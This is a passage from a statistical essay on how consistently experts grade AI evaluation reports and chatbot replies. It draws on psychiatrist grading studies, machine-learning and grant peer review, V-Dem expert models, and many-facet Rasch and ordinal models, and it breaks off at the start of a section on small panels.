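The psychiatrists also tended to disagree more about replies to people in greater danger. Grades were on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three grades for replies about suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues call this a "high-stakes paradox", because one might expect experts to agree most about how to respond to a suicidal person. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest on a five-point scale, and the psychiatrists disagreed just as much about replies on hallucinations as about those on suicide.

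### The case for clinical frameworks

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different clinical frameworks, not because of measurement error. They use "framework" to mean the mental models and methods behind a psychiatrist's practice, including the influence of personal and cultural experience. A framework in this sense includes a view of what a good reply must do, but is broader than that.

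Their argument is based partly on the grades, which differed in a consistent direction. A graded higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. On boundaries, which concerns whether a reply makes clear what an AI can't do, alpha was well below zero. C gave 92% of the replies a 2 for boundaries, including 96% of those that A gave a 4.

In the interviews, A described checking first whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive them away. C stressed cultural context, and wanted chatbots to tell users explicitly that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Jafari and colleagues regard all three positions as legitimate; as B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers doubt that more calibration or discussion would help, since a psychiatrist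 could agree with the others only by abandoning a considered position.

### Do the grades support it?

A consistent direction shows that the psychiatrists differed in strictness, but the cause could be habit instead of a clinical framework.

The psychiatrists differed greatly in strictness on the boundaries criterion. Their three average grades have a variance of 0.82, almost none of which comes from residuals, because each average covers 360 replies. A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s, and C gave nearly every reply a 2, so neither psychiatrist's grades varied much between replies. Strictness therefore accounts for more than half of the variance in a single grade on this criterion, unless the variance of B's grades was about three times that of A's.

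The negative alpha adds less than it seems to. Jafari and colleagues interpret it to mean that when one psychiatrist gave a high grade, the others systematically gave low ones. This sounds as though the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders, but the definition of alpha doesn't require that:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In the version for numerical grades, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two grades for the same item. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two grades in the table, regardless of item or rater.

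Suppose one rater gives two items a 4 and a 5, and another gives the same items a 1 and a 2. The raters agree about which item is better, and even by how much. Their grades differ by 3 points on each item, so the observed disagreement is 9. The four grades form six pairs, with squared differences of 1, 9, 4, 16, 9 and 1. These average 6.67, so

alpha = 1 − 9 / 6.67 = −0.35

Alpha is negative because the expected disagreement includes pairs of grades from the same rater, which are close together. The ordinal version of alpha, which uses ranks instead of grades, gives −0.20 in this example. The relative coefficient for the same four grades is 1 and the absolute coefficient is 0.10. A large enough gap in strictness can therefore make alpha negative even when the raters rank every item identically.

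C's grades for boundaries have a similar problem. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4 (96%) and 169 of the other 190 (89%). Because C gave almost every reply a 2 regardless of A's grade, it means little that C gave a 2 to most of the replies that A gave a 4.

Jafari and colleagues describe their harm scale inconsistently. In the rubric in their appendix, a 1 for severity of harm means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means that there is no foreseeable harm. But in their results, they write that higher grades on the two harm criteria mean more harm. They conclude that C, whose averages on these criteria were 4.73 and 4.78, saw the replies as both more dangerous and less helpful than the other psychiatrists did, and they treat this as a sign of a unified framework. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, C thought the replies were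 safer than the other psychiatrists did, while giving them the lowest grades for boundaries and empathy.

The appendix is more likely to be right, because the grading screen showed the full description of every level. It also matches the general statement in the methods that 1 is the worst grade and 5 the best. C's framework could still be coherent, since a harmless reply can be a poor one, but it would differ from the one Jafari and colleagues describe.

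### What the interviews add

The interviews are therefore the main evidence. C's account of the boundaries criterion is the strongest part, because it is specific enough to test. C said that a reply earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few replies did. If that is right, most of the 28 replies that C didn't grade 2 should contain such a reminder. Jafari and colleagues don't report checking this, but they have published the data, so someone else could.

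The rubric's wording probably contributed too. A 2 for boundaries describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role. A reply with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits none of the five levels, so the raters had to use their own criteria. Rater A said that a reply was appropriate if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, while rater C gave priority to the missing disclaimer.

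If the rubric had asked about disclaimers and overstepping separately, A and C might have given the same grades on both and disagreed instead about how much a missing disclaimer matters. That is still a disagreement about the framework, so Jafari and colleagues are right that a better rubric wouldn't have removed it. But readers could have seen exactly what A and C disagreed about, and the grades for each criterion might have been much more reliable.

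The broader descriptions of the psychiatrists' philosophies are weaker evidence. The interviews took place after the grading, and the researchers analysed them to explain the patterns they had found. Researchers who already know that A gave high grades can easily find a reason in an hour of conversation. "Safety-first" could have explained low grades just as well, since a psychiatrist who worries most about harm might find more of it, but B gave the lowest grades on the harm criteria.

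Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that each psychiatrist graded each reply only once, so the residual contains an unknown amount of noise. Some of that noise surely comes from carelessness, since each psychiatrist entered 2,880 grades.

Jafari and colleagues call their study an existence proof, meaning it shows that this kind of expert disagreement can occur, but not how common it is. The proof is fairly convincing for the boundaries criterion. A difference in standards seems plausible for empathy, where expert C's average was 1.24 points below expert A's. The evidence for the other six criteria is thin.

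### What an average of more psychiatrists would estimate

By the Spearman–Brown formula, a panel would need 9 psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.75 at the pooled value, 8 for active listening and 32 for boundaries. These are rough projections from the ratings of three psychiatrists who trained in the United States, and a panel from several countries might need to be larger.

The average grade from 32 psychiatrists would be quite reliable, meaning close to the average from all psychiatrists like these three. In that sense, Jafari and colleagues are wrong to argue that no number of extra raters can resolve the disagreement. But the average wouldn't settle whether a chatbot has to say that it isn't a professional.

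If raters A and B give a reply a 4 for boundaries and rater C gives it a 2, the average is 3.3. The nearest rubric level is 3, which describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. That description matches neither A's view that the reply handles its limits well nor C's view that it lacks a necessary warning.

Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring reliability separately for each criterion before deciding whether to average. They also recommend that experts state their frameworks before grading, so that users of the grades can see which framework each one came from.

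### Reviewers of machine-learning papers

Cortes and Lawrence chaired the programme of the 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where 1,474 reviewers gave about 6,000 scores to 1,678 submissions on a ten-point scale. To correct for differences in reviewers' strictness, the chairs fitted a model with the same three parts as the crossed model.

| Source | Variance component | Share of a single score |
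|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1.28 | 46% |
| Reviewer | 0.24 | 9% |
| Residual | 1.27 | 46% |

Cortes and Lawrence report that about half of the variation in scores is "subjective". This figure excludes reviewer effects, so it compares the residual only with the paper component. They suggest that reviewers' residuals reflect differences in expertise or perspective. Some surely do, but the residual also contains misreadings and occasion noise. Reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter and gave higher scores with less confidence, which suggests haste rather than a different view of good research.

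The chairs also chose about 10% of the submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees with different reviewers. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. That share would have been a little under a quarter if they had accepted papers at random, so they did better than chance, but not by much.

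The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, again with about 10% of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports almost the same result: about half of the accepted papers would likely change if the process ran again. The field was much larger by then, so one year's reviewers can't explain the inconsistency.

The two committees' average scores for a paper had a correlation of 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence say that this is consistent with their model, which predicts 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50. But that is the expected correlation between two single reviewers. Each committee's average came from at least three reviewers, so the prediction should be

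1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27 / 3) = 0.75

The observed correlation between averages of three reviewers' scores is 0.55, well below the 0.75 expected under the model, and its standard error of 0.065 is too small to explain the gap. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.55 corresponds to a relative coefficient of about 0.29 for one reviewer, compared with 0.50 under the model.

One possible explanation is that the reviewers on a committee influenced one another. They discussed the papers, and if some changed their scores to match a persuasive colleague, the model would attribute their shared opinion to the quality of the paper. A second committee wouldn't share that opinion. Whatever the cause, agreement within a committee seems to have overstated how well another committee would agree with it. Variance components estimated from grades that experts have already discussed are likely to have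 the same problem.

Cortes and Lawrence add that consistent committees aren't necessarily correct. Two committees that judged papers by the number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. Among the 414 accepted papers they could trace, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation (0.05) with later citations. Among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The result for accepted papers may exaggerate the reviewers' failure, since those papers mostly have high scores and a narrow range makes any correlation hard to detect.

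### Reviewers of grant applications

Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders and analysed 89,284 of them, covering 24,690 applications. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 at the Foundation Dam to 0.29 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. To reach a reliability of 0.75, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application, but they used 3 to 5 on average.

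Earlier studies found similar values, including 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and between 0.17 and 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation. The corrected figure for NeurIPS papers, 0.29, falls within this range, unlike the 0.46 in the table of studies.

In the Norwegian study, Hesselberg and colleagues analysed the variance in disagreement, which they measured as the distance between a reviewer's score and the average score for the application. Reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of this variance, applications for 24.1% and the residual for 55.2%, with most of the remainder due to differences between funders. These shares can easily be mistaken for the variance components of a grade. The 24.1% means that some applications divided reviewers more than others did, not that applications differed in quality by that amount.

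The 3.1% doesn't measure strictness either. If every application had two reviewers, one who always scored a point above the average and one who always scored a point below, strictness would explain all of the disagreement. But every reviewer would be exactly one point from the average, so the reviewer share would be zero.

Another of their calculations gives better evidence on strictness. When they standardised each reviewer's scores, which removes any general harshness or leniency, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Together with the 9% at NeurIPS, this suggests that differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement in peer review. But the psychiatrists' grades for boundaries show that strictness can be the main source of disagreement on a criterion where experts hold different standards.

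Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement among reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge than among general panel members, although they had expected less. Specialists may notice debatable points that others miss, or they may receive the most complex applications, and the data can't separate these explanations. In-depth reviews had about 6% less disagreement. Giving raters more time with an evaluation report might therefore improve consistency more than finding raters who know more about the subject. The higher disagreement isn't a reason to avoid specialists, since raters can also agree because they both overlooked a flaw.

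Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond applied a similar model to Australian grant proposals in 2003. According to Hesselberg and colleagues' summary of that line of research, reviewers who assessed many proposals were stricter and more reliable than those who assessed few. Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond later concluded from 10,023 ratings that the Australian Research Council's funding decisions depended substantially on chance. Few people have graded many AI evaluation reports, so most panels will probably resemble the less experienced reviewers.

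According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones, and their expertise made no difference. Yet their scores were further apart for the poorer applications. Part of the contrast comes from the cut-off, because two reviewers can differ widely about a weak application and still both reject it. A pass mark for evaluation reports could likewise make experts seem to agree more about bad reports than they do.

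*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union research programme, is the one apparent exception to these low figures. It found very high agreement among experts, even in the assessments they made before meeting. But it measured how close the scores were, and close scores can still have low reliability. In the Norwegian data, the Foundation Dam had both the smallest disagreements of the four funders and the lowest reliability, because its applications received similar scores. The same may have happened with the Marie Curie proposals, since most of them were good.

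### Audits of AI software

Hou and colleagues studied 75 "skills", packages that tell an AI agent how to do a medical research task such as searching the literature or designing an experiment. Two experts graded each skill from 0 to 100 and placed it in one of four categories, from "production ready" to "reject".

The experts' scores had a reliability of 0.30 and differed by 13.8 points on average and 50.6 at most. The experts chose the same release category for only 28 of the 75 skills. Hou and colleagues attribute the low reliability to the lack of a calibration session. This may be part of the explanation, but the psychiatrists had a calibration session and their grades were no more reliable. The reliability estimate is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.49. To reach a reliability of 0.75, a panel would need 35 experts if the true value is at the bottom of that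 interval and 4 if it is at the top.

The study can't show how much strictness contributed, because one person graded the first 45 skills as "Expert 1" and a colleague graded the other 30. If one was harsh and the other lenient, their effects would partly cancel out in the "Expert 1" average and end up in the residual.

Disagreement depended heavily on the type of skill. The experts' release decisions needed adjudication for all 15 academic writing skills, but for only 1 of the 15 that designed research protocols. The protocol skills all had combined scores of 80 or more, so the experts may have agreed because none of them had serious flaws. Or experts may share clearer standards for protocols than for academic writing. Combining all 75 skills would hide this contrast, and a panel grading evaluation reports could have similar differences between, say, benchmark results and arguments about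 risk.

The security study produced much higher agreement. Huang and colleagues listed 15 security controls, such as a record of the software's components or a plan for responding to incidents. For each control, the rubric described four levels, 0 to 3, and named the files that could count as evidence. Two assessors independently scored two open-source AI projects, KServe and vLLM. They gave the same score on 18 of 30 items and differed by more than one level on only one. Cohen's kappa was 0.41 when only exact matches counted, and 0.73 when disagreements were weighted by the square of the difference between the two scores.

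Huang and colleagues published every score, so readers can calculate the variance components. Items account for about 73% of the variance in a single score and the residual for 27%. The estimated variance from differences in assessor strictness is slightly negative, so it counts as zero. Naming the files probably improved agreement a great deal, since the assessors couldn't disagree about where to look.

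However, an item here is one control in one project, and most of the variance between items comes from the controls. For example, both assessors gave both projects a 0 for a component list and a 2 for performance monitoring. This kind of agreement shows that the assessors could tell a common practice from a rare one, but not that they could tell a secure project from an insecure one, which two projects are far too few to test. High agreement across the criteria of a rubric for evaluation reports could be similarly uninformative about which report is better.

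On published checksums, which let users verify that a file is genuine, one assessor gave both KServe and vLLM a 1 and the other gave both a 0. This could be a stable difference in how they read the control. On vulnerability scanning, the first assessor gave KServe a 0 and vLLM a 2, while the second gave them a 2 and a 1, so the first was stricter on KServe but more lenient on vLLM. Across all 15 controls, the estimated rater × criterion component is zero. This means the assessors' differences on each control were no more consistent across the two projects than expected by chance, although 30 items are too few to rule out a small effect.

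Huang and colleagues report that disagreements clustered where a project described a practice but had no file that an assessor could inspect. For instance, a project's documentation might say that developers scan for vulnerabilities, but the project might show no sign of an automatic check that enforces this. One assessor could accept the statement while the other wanted proof. If reviewing the evidence again didn't resolve the disagreement, the lower score stood.

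This result is discouraging for evaluation reports, which consist largely of descriptions. When a developer writes that it made a serious effort to get the best performance out of its model, raters usually have no file they can open to check. They have to decide how much detail makes the claim credible, and how far to trust the developer if that detail is missing. Even if a more exact rubric specifies which details must appear, two raters who agree that those details are present may still disagree about whether to believe them, because the rubric can't supply the evidence.

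## When grades are not evenly spaced numbers

The crossed model assumes that one point represents the same amount of quality everywhere on the scale. In most grading schemes, raters instead choose among levels, such as letters or "partially satisfied", that have an order but no known spacing. Statisticians call such a scale ordinal. The organisers then decide how many points each level is worth. STREAM's scoring system, for instance, puts "partially satisfied" halfway between the other two levels. This would be misleading if raters gave partial credit for one relevant sentence but full credit only for several pages of detail.

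### Grade points near the bottom of the scale

The Future of Life Institute converts letters to US grade points, and most neighbouring letters are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart. Its published key omits the value of a D−, but the results imply that it is 0.7. Alibaba Cloud received a D− with an overall average of 0.87, and xAI received an F with 0.65. The other overall grades in the table also fit a rule that a company gets a letter once its average reaches that letter's value. The step from F to D− is therefore about twice as large as any other. The institute's web page shows that the whole letters are evenly spaced, but there is no F+ between F and D−.

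This spacing affects both the variance components and the rankings. If one rater gives an A and another an A−, their squared difference is 0.09. If one gives a D− and the other an F, the squared difference is 0.49, so the same one-step disagreement counts more than five times as much.

The spacing between grades can change a ranking. Suppose three raters give one company a C+, a C and an F, and another company a C−, a C− and a D. In grade points, the second company has the higher average, 1.47 to 1.43. If the grades were evenly spaced, with F at 0 and C+ at 6, the first would have the higher average, 3.67 to 3.33. Neither spacing is obviously correct, so a ranking that depends on the choice isn't very informative.

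Grades also hide differences at the ends of the scale. Four of the nine companies got an F in Risk Assessment. A strict rater and a lenient one may both give a company an F even though the strict one thinks much worse of it, because there is no lower grade. The difference in severity then shows up only in the grades of companies above the bottom of the scale.

### A constant difference that looks like an interaction

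Suppose two raters mark criteria as passed or failed, and one is stricter than the other by the same amount for every report. The gap between their pass rates can still vary widely from report to report.

| | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Difference in pass rate | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak report | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Middling report | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Strong report | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1 |

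The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 means a probability of 0.50, and a logit of 1 means 0.73. The strict rater is always 1 logit lower. This greatly reduces the middling report's probability of passing, which is near 0.50, but barely changes the strong report's, which is near 1.

The crossed model, applied to the pass rates, would estimate an average severity gap of about 0.10 and assign the rest to the residual. An analyst might then conclude that the strict rater had a particular objection to the middling report. On the logit scale, the severity gap is the same for every report, so there is no residual.

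Getting the strict rater still hurts the developer of the middling report more than the others, so the difference in pass rates is real. But it isn't evidence that the raters disagree about that report in particular.

Changing the spacing between grades can't remove every interaction. In the invented example with grades from 0 to 10, rater B ranked report 2 above report 3, and rater C ranked them the other way around. No respacing that keeps the grades in order can make the two raters agree. Reversals like this are better evidence of a real interaction than uneven gaps, although occasion noise can also cause reversals.

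### The many-facet Rasch model

Linacre's many-facet Rasch model (1989) estimates severity on the logit scale. It builds on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and its "facets" are the things that affect a grade, here the report, the criterion and the rater. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, describe the standard version. With Greek letters for the terms, it is

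ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ*ₙ − *δ*ᵢ − *ρ*ⱼ − *τ*ₖ

- *P*ₖ is the probability that the rater chooses level *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the level just below it.
- *θ*ₙ is the quality of report *n*.
- *δ*ᵢ is the difficulty of criterion *i*.
- *ρ*ⱼ is the severity of rater *j*.
- *τ*ₖ is the threshold for level *k*, which shows how much harder it is to reach that level from the one below.

For example, suppose a criterion has three levels with thresholds of −1 and +1, and a report's quality is 1 logit above the criterion's difficulty. For a rater of average severity (0), the log-odds of "partially satisfied" over "not satisfied" are 1 − (−1) = 2, and those of "satisfied" over "partially satisfied" are 1 − 1 = 0. Because *e*² is about 7.4, the probabilities of "not satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "satisfied" are in the ratio 1 : 7.4 : 7.4.

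| | Not satisfied | Partially satisfied | Satisfied | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rater | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Rater stricter by 1 logit | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The stricter rater lowers this report's average grade by 0.20 points. A report that is 3 logits better would lose only 0.04 points, going from 0.98 to 0.94.

Software estimates all the terms together from the grades, including the thresholds, so there is no need to assume that the levels are evenly spaced. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the model treats each rater as an independent expert rather than a "scoring machine". Under the model, raters of equal severity will therefore sometimes give different grades.

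The model can also predict the grade each report would get from a rater of average severity. These severity-adjusted grades are most useful when different raters graded different reports, but, as with a mixed model, the reports still need some raters in common. Wind and Jones (2017), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, note that this advice is common but that researchers had not thoroughly studied which shared items work best.

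### Raters with their own thresholds

The standard model assumes that every rater spaces the levels in the same way. Some raters avoid the top and bottom of any scale, a habit known as centrality. They may be no stricter than other raters on average, but they mark strong reports down and weak ones up.

The remedy is to replace *τ*ₖ with *τ*ⱼₖ, a separate set of thresholds for each rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use this version and measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds. A large value indicates centrality, because a report must be excellent to get the top level from that rater and terrible to get the bottom one. (They also write that such raters have thresholds close together, which contradicts their own measure and seems to be a slip.)

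Estimating separate thresholds for each rater takes a lot of data. STREAM's three levels require two thresholds per rater, which a panel could estimate from a few dozen criterion grades if the rater used every level often enough. The Future of Life Institute's 13 letter grades would require 12 thresholds per rater, and no rater there gives more than 54 grades.

Analysts sometimes look for centrality with fit statistics instead, which compare a rater's grades with the model's predictions. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior* explains that raters who stick to the middle are usually too predictable, which pushes their fit statistics well below the expected value of 1. Jin and Eckes (2022) tested this and found that infit, one of the standard fit statistics, is unsuitable for detecting centrality. It led to wrong conclusions about which raters favoured the middle when criteria differed greatly in difficulty.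 Estimating each rater's thresholds is safer where the data allow it.

### How V-Dem combines experts' ratings

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) has faced this problem on a far larger scale. More than 3,000 experts have rated countries on questions such as whether the state kills its political opponents. Most rate only one or two countries, so one expert may answer "occasionally" where another would answer "frequently".

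Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, compared six ways of combining these ratings with a plain average. The most complete model gives each expert individual thresholds and a reliability, *β*ⱼ. If *z* is the true situation in a country in a given year, then

probability of a rating of *k* or lower = Φ(*τ*ⱼₖ − *β*ⱼ*z*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If *β*ⱼ is near zero, the expert's ratings hardly depend on the situation, and the model gives them little weight. Because the data are sparse, the model assumes that experts on the same country have similar thresholds. A model for a panel grading AI evaluation reports could assume the same of experts in the same specialty, such as biosecurity or benchmark design.

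On the question about political killings, which 1,048 experts answered on a five-point scale, the models' estimates correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.99 and were close to the plain averages. The main gain was in precision. For Russia and Turkey, the confidence intervals around the averages were often as wide as the whole scale, and the models narrowed them.

Marquardt and Pemstein also simulated ratings under 21 sets of assumptions about how experts differ. The model with individual thresholds and reliabilities generally did about as well as the average when experts were similar, and much better when their reliability varied greatly. When experts' thresholds were all shifted strongly in one direction, a simpler model with a single shift per expert did slightly better. The results are encouraging for a project with as much data as V-Dem, but they don't show that so many quantities could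 be estimated from the ratings of a panel of seven.

The reliability term is risky if experts have different frameworks. One expert on Russia rated Stalin's rule as the period with the greatest freedom from political killings, probably because they read the scale backwards. One expert on Canada reported occasional political killings until the 1960s, while all the others reported none. Marquardt and Pemstein cite both cases as signs that reliability varies. But the expert on Canada may have had a considered view about which deaths count as political, and the model would still reduce that expert's influence. Marquardt and Pemstein acknowledge in a footnote that the model can mistake systematic differences for random error. On a panel grading evaluation reports, the model could give little weight to the only rater who puts uncertainty first.

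### Anchoring vignettes

V-Dem has also used anchoring vignettes, a method that Gary King and colleagues developed for surveys. Everyone rates the same short descriptions of imaginary cases, and the ratings show how each person uses the scale.

Suppose an organiser writes vignettes describing a good, a middling and a poor evaluation report. One rater grades them 8, 5 and 3, and another grades them 6, 4 and 2. Both then give a real report a 5, but they have different opinions of it. The first rater considers it as good as the middling vignette, while the second places it between the middling and good ones.

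The method assumes that people grade the vignettes as they grade real cases, understand each vignette in the same way, and rank the vignettes in the same order. If a vignette has an excellent threat model but no discussion of uncertainty, raters D and E, who weight those two criteria differently, may rank it differently. An organiser could include vignettes that differ in overall quality to see how raters use the scale, and vignettes that trade one criterion against another to see whether raters have different frameworks.

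Vignettes take minutes to grade, so they are a quick way to give a small panel more shared material. However, raters may treat a paragraph about an imaginary report more casually than a 200-page system card.

### The hierarchical rater model

The many-facet Rasch model treats each additional rater as independent evidence about a report's quality. With enough raters, the estimate would seem almost perfectly precise, even if they had all applied only one criterion. Patz, Junker, Johnson and Mariano introduced the hierarchical rater model in 2002 to correct this overstated precision.

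Their model has two stages. In the first, a report's quality affects what they call its ideal rating, the level it deserves on each criterion. In the second, raters try to identify that level and sometimes get it wrong.

probability of choosing level *k* ∝ exp(−(*k* − ideal level − bias)² / (2 × spread²))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The bias is how far above or below the ideal level a rater tends to grade, and the spread is how inconsistent the rater is. Suppose the levels are 0, 1 and 2, and a report deserves a 1. A rater with a bias of −0.5 and a spread of 0.5 would give it 0 and 1 equally often, and 2 about 1% of the time.

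More raters make the ideal levels clearer, but they can't make up for too few criteria. That seems right for evaluation reports, because twenty people who check the same table learn little about the rest of the document.

The drawback is that the model assumes a report deserves a single level on each criterion. If half the panel thinks a written caveat counts as stating uncertainty and the other half wants confidence intervals, two levels are defensible, but the model would treat the difference as bias or inconsistency.

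### Recent applications to AI evaluation

No one appears to have applied these models to grades of AI evaluation reports. Researchers have applied them to human grades of AI-written text, which is a shorter grading task with more data.

Niu and colleagues used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations designed to provoke it. They randomly chose five raters and 100 conversations. Each rater answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions about each conversation, such as whether it contained misinformation.

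The raters' severity ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits. For the same conversation and question, the most lenient rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers were about 12 times the most severe rater's. "Severe" is a confusing label here. A "yes" meant that the rater had found harm, so the rater with the highest severity found the least harm and was the easiest on the chatbot.

Niu and colleagues also report a "separation reliability" of 0.99 for the raters, which means that the analysis could reliably tell them apart by severity. Readers could easily mistake this figure for excellent agreement, but the average intraclass correlation was only 0.24, and pairs of raters gave identical answers between 28% and 63% of the time.

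All five raters had infit values close to 1, so each was about as consistent as the model predicts. Niu and colleagues conclude that the raters differed because they interpreted safety differently, not because of random error. The infit values don't show that interpretation was the cause, since a rater who habitually answered "no" when in doubt would be just as consistent. Niu and colleagues also argue that classical methods can't explain such disagreements, but the crossed model separates rater severity from the residual too.

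The levels themselves caused trouble. "Unsure" was never the most likely answer for any amount of harm, so the three-level scale worked almost like a choice between yes and no. An organiser who scored "unsure" as half a "yes" would be giving it a meaning that the raters' answers don't support. STREAM's "partially satisfied" is a clearer level than "unsure", but it would be worth making the same check. (The paper also discusses a nine-point scale that these data don't have, so its details deserve some caution.)

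Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected for news summaries. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 19 sources on four criteria, using a scale from 1 to 7. The sources included AI models, human writers and a method that copied an article's first three sentences. In the raw averages, T5 ranked highest among the AI models. After adjustment for rater severity and centrality, two models trained on human feedback outranked both T5 and the human writers. One rater who graded the leading model was unusually severe and favoured the middle of the scale.

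The new ranking is uncertain because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate Rasch model for each source, as the data couldn't support one model covering all 19. Each fit sets its own zero point, so a score of 1 may not mean the same thing for two different sources. They describe the work as a proof of concept, but it does show that adjustment can change which source ranks first. That is a good reason to publish both rankings and explain any difference.

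### A template for ordinal models

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) offers a more flexible approach, with released code, for researchers who use AI models as graders. Its model assumes that each grade reflects a position *φ* on a continuous scale, which cutpoints *c*ⱼ divide into levels.

logit(probability of a grade of *j* or lower) = *c*ⱼ − *φ*

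The analyst then builds *φ* from whatever might affect the grade. For overall grades of evaluation reports, a suitable version would be

*φ* = report quality − rater severity + report × rater interaction

For criterion grades, the analyst would add the criterion and its interactions with reports and raters.

In their illustration with simulated grades from 1 to 10, the widest step between cutpoints was 1.82 and the narrowest was 0.62. A one-point gain therefore required almost three times as much improvement across the widest step as across the narrowest.

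Dubois and colleagues also separate severity from other disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha for the simulated grades was below zero, but it rose substantially when they removed each grader's average severity, so most of the disagreement came from severity. The same calculation would be informative for the psychiatrists' grades, where alpha was also negative on several criteria.

If the effects are random, this kind of model also yields variance components. The noise in a single grade has a fixed variance of π² / 3, or about 3.29, on the logit scale. If the report variance is 4 and the rater and interaction variances are 1 each, the relative coefficient for one rater is 4 / (4 + 1 + 3.29) = 0.48, and the absolute coefficient is 4 / (4 + 1 + 1 + 3.29) = 0.43. Both coefficients describe the underlying scale, so they aren't directly comparable with coefficients calculated from grade points.

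An ordinal model still can't separate interaction from noise without repeated grades. Dubois and colleagues estimated interactions between graders and questions by simulating 50 answers to each question and having every grader score all of them. Their ordinal model gives all graders the same cutpoints, so an analyst who suspects centrality would have to let the cutpoints vary by grader.

### Disagreement that severity-adjusted grades can hide

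The standard Rasch model gives each rater one severity and has no interaction term. It would therefore give reports 2 and 3 the same adjusted grade, even though raters D and E, who use different weights, each think one of the two reports is clearly better.

Other disagreement about the framework ends up in the severity estimate, so adjusting for severity removes it, as subtracting rater effects from raw grades does. A published table of adjusted grades would look fairer than the raw one but omit the disagreement the rater most wanted to express.

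Fit statistics can reveal part of what the model leaves out. Outfit is the average of a rater's squared residuals, each divided by the variance predicted by the model. Suppose a strong report has a 0.95 chance of passing each of 20 criteria. Each pass adds about 0.05 to the sum being averaged, and each fail adds 19. If the rater fails the report on one criterion, outfit is (19 + 19 × 0.05) / 20, or about 1, its expected value under the model. If the rater fails it on three, outfit is about 2.9, well above the usual upper limit of 1.5.

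An organiser can use a high fit statistic to identify which rater's grades to check, but not to explain why they are unusual. The rater may have three principled objections or may have skipped an appendix. A normal value doesn't prove that the raters share a framework. All five DICES raters fitted well, yet Niu and colleagues' own tests indicated that the six questions measured several different things. Fit statistics mostly compare raters with the rest of the panel, so if the whole panel is divided, each rater can look normal.

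Adding interaction terms is more direct. Rasch analysts often do this in a second step, which they call bias analysis. They compare a rater's total on one criterion or report with the total that the model predicts, and investigate differences of at least two standard errors. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training*, a study of people who assess aircrews, recommends asking raters about the crews to which they gave unexpected grades. This is sensible for evaluation reports too, since the rater may know the reason. The study also suggests that assessors could correct those crews' scores if everyone involved agrees. But if an unexpected grade reflects an expert's considered objection, correcting it would remove that objection from the results.

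The estimates are imprecise unless each pair has many grades. For pass-or-fail grades near 50%, the standard error is about 2 / √*n* logits, where *n* is the number of grades. If a rater applies 28 criteria to a report, the standard error for that rater's interaction with the report is about 0.4 logits. A rater's interaction with a single criterion is estimated from only one grade per report. With four reports, the standard error is 1 logit, so a drop in the rater's chance of passing a report on that criterion from 0.50 to 0.12 would be barely detectable.

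Testing every pair also produces false alarms. Eight raters and 28 criteria make 224 pairs, and about ten would exceed two standard errors by chance. An organiser who expects a dispute over particular criteria, such as the treatment of uncertainty, should name them before looking at the grades and test those first.

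## When raters and reports are few, selected or not independent

The formulas for variance components assume that raters and reports are random samples, that raters err independently and that every report is equally hard to grade. Seven invited experts who read the same briefing probably satisfy none of these assumptions. Some violations only make the estimates less precise, but others bias them in a predictable direction.

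### How little a small panel shows about severity

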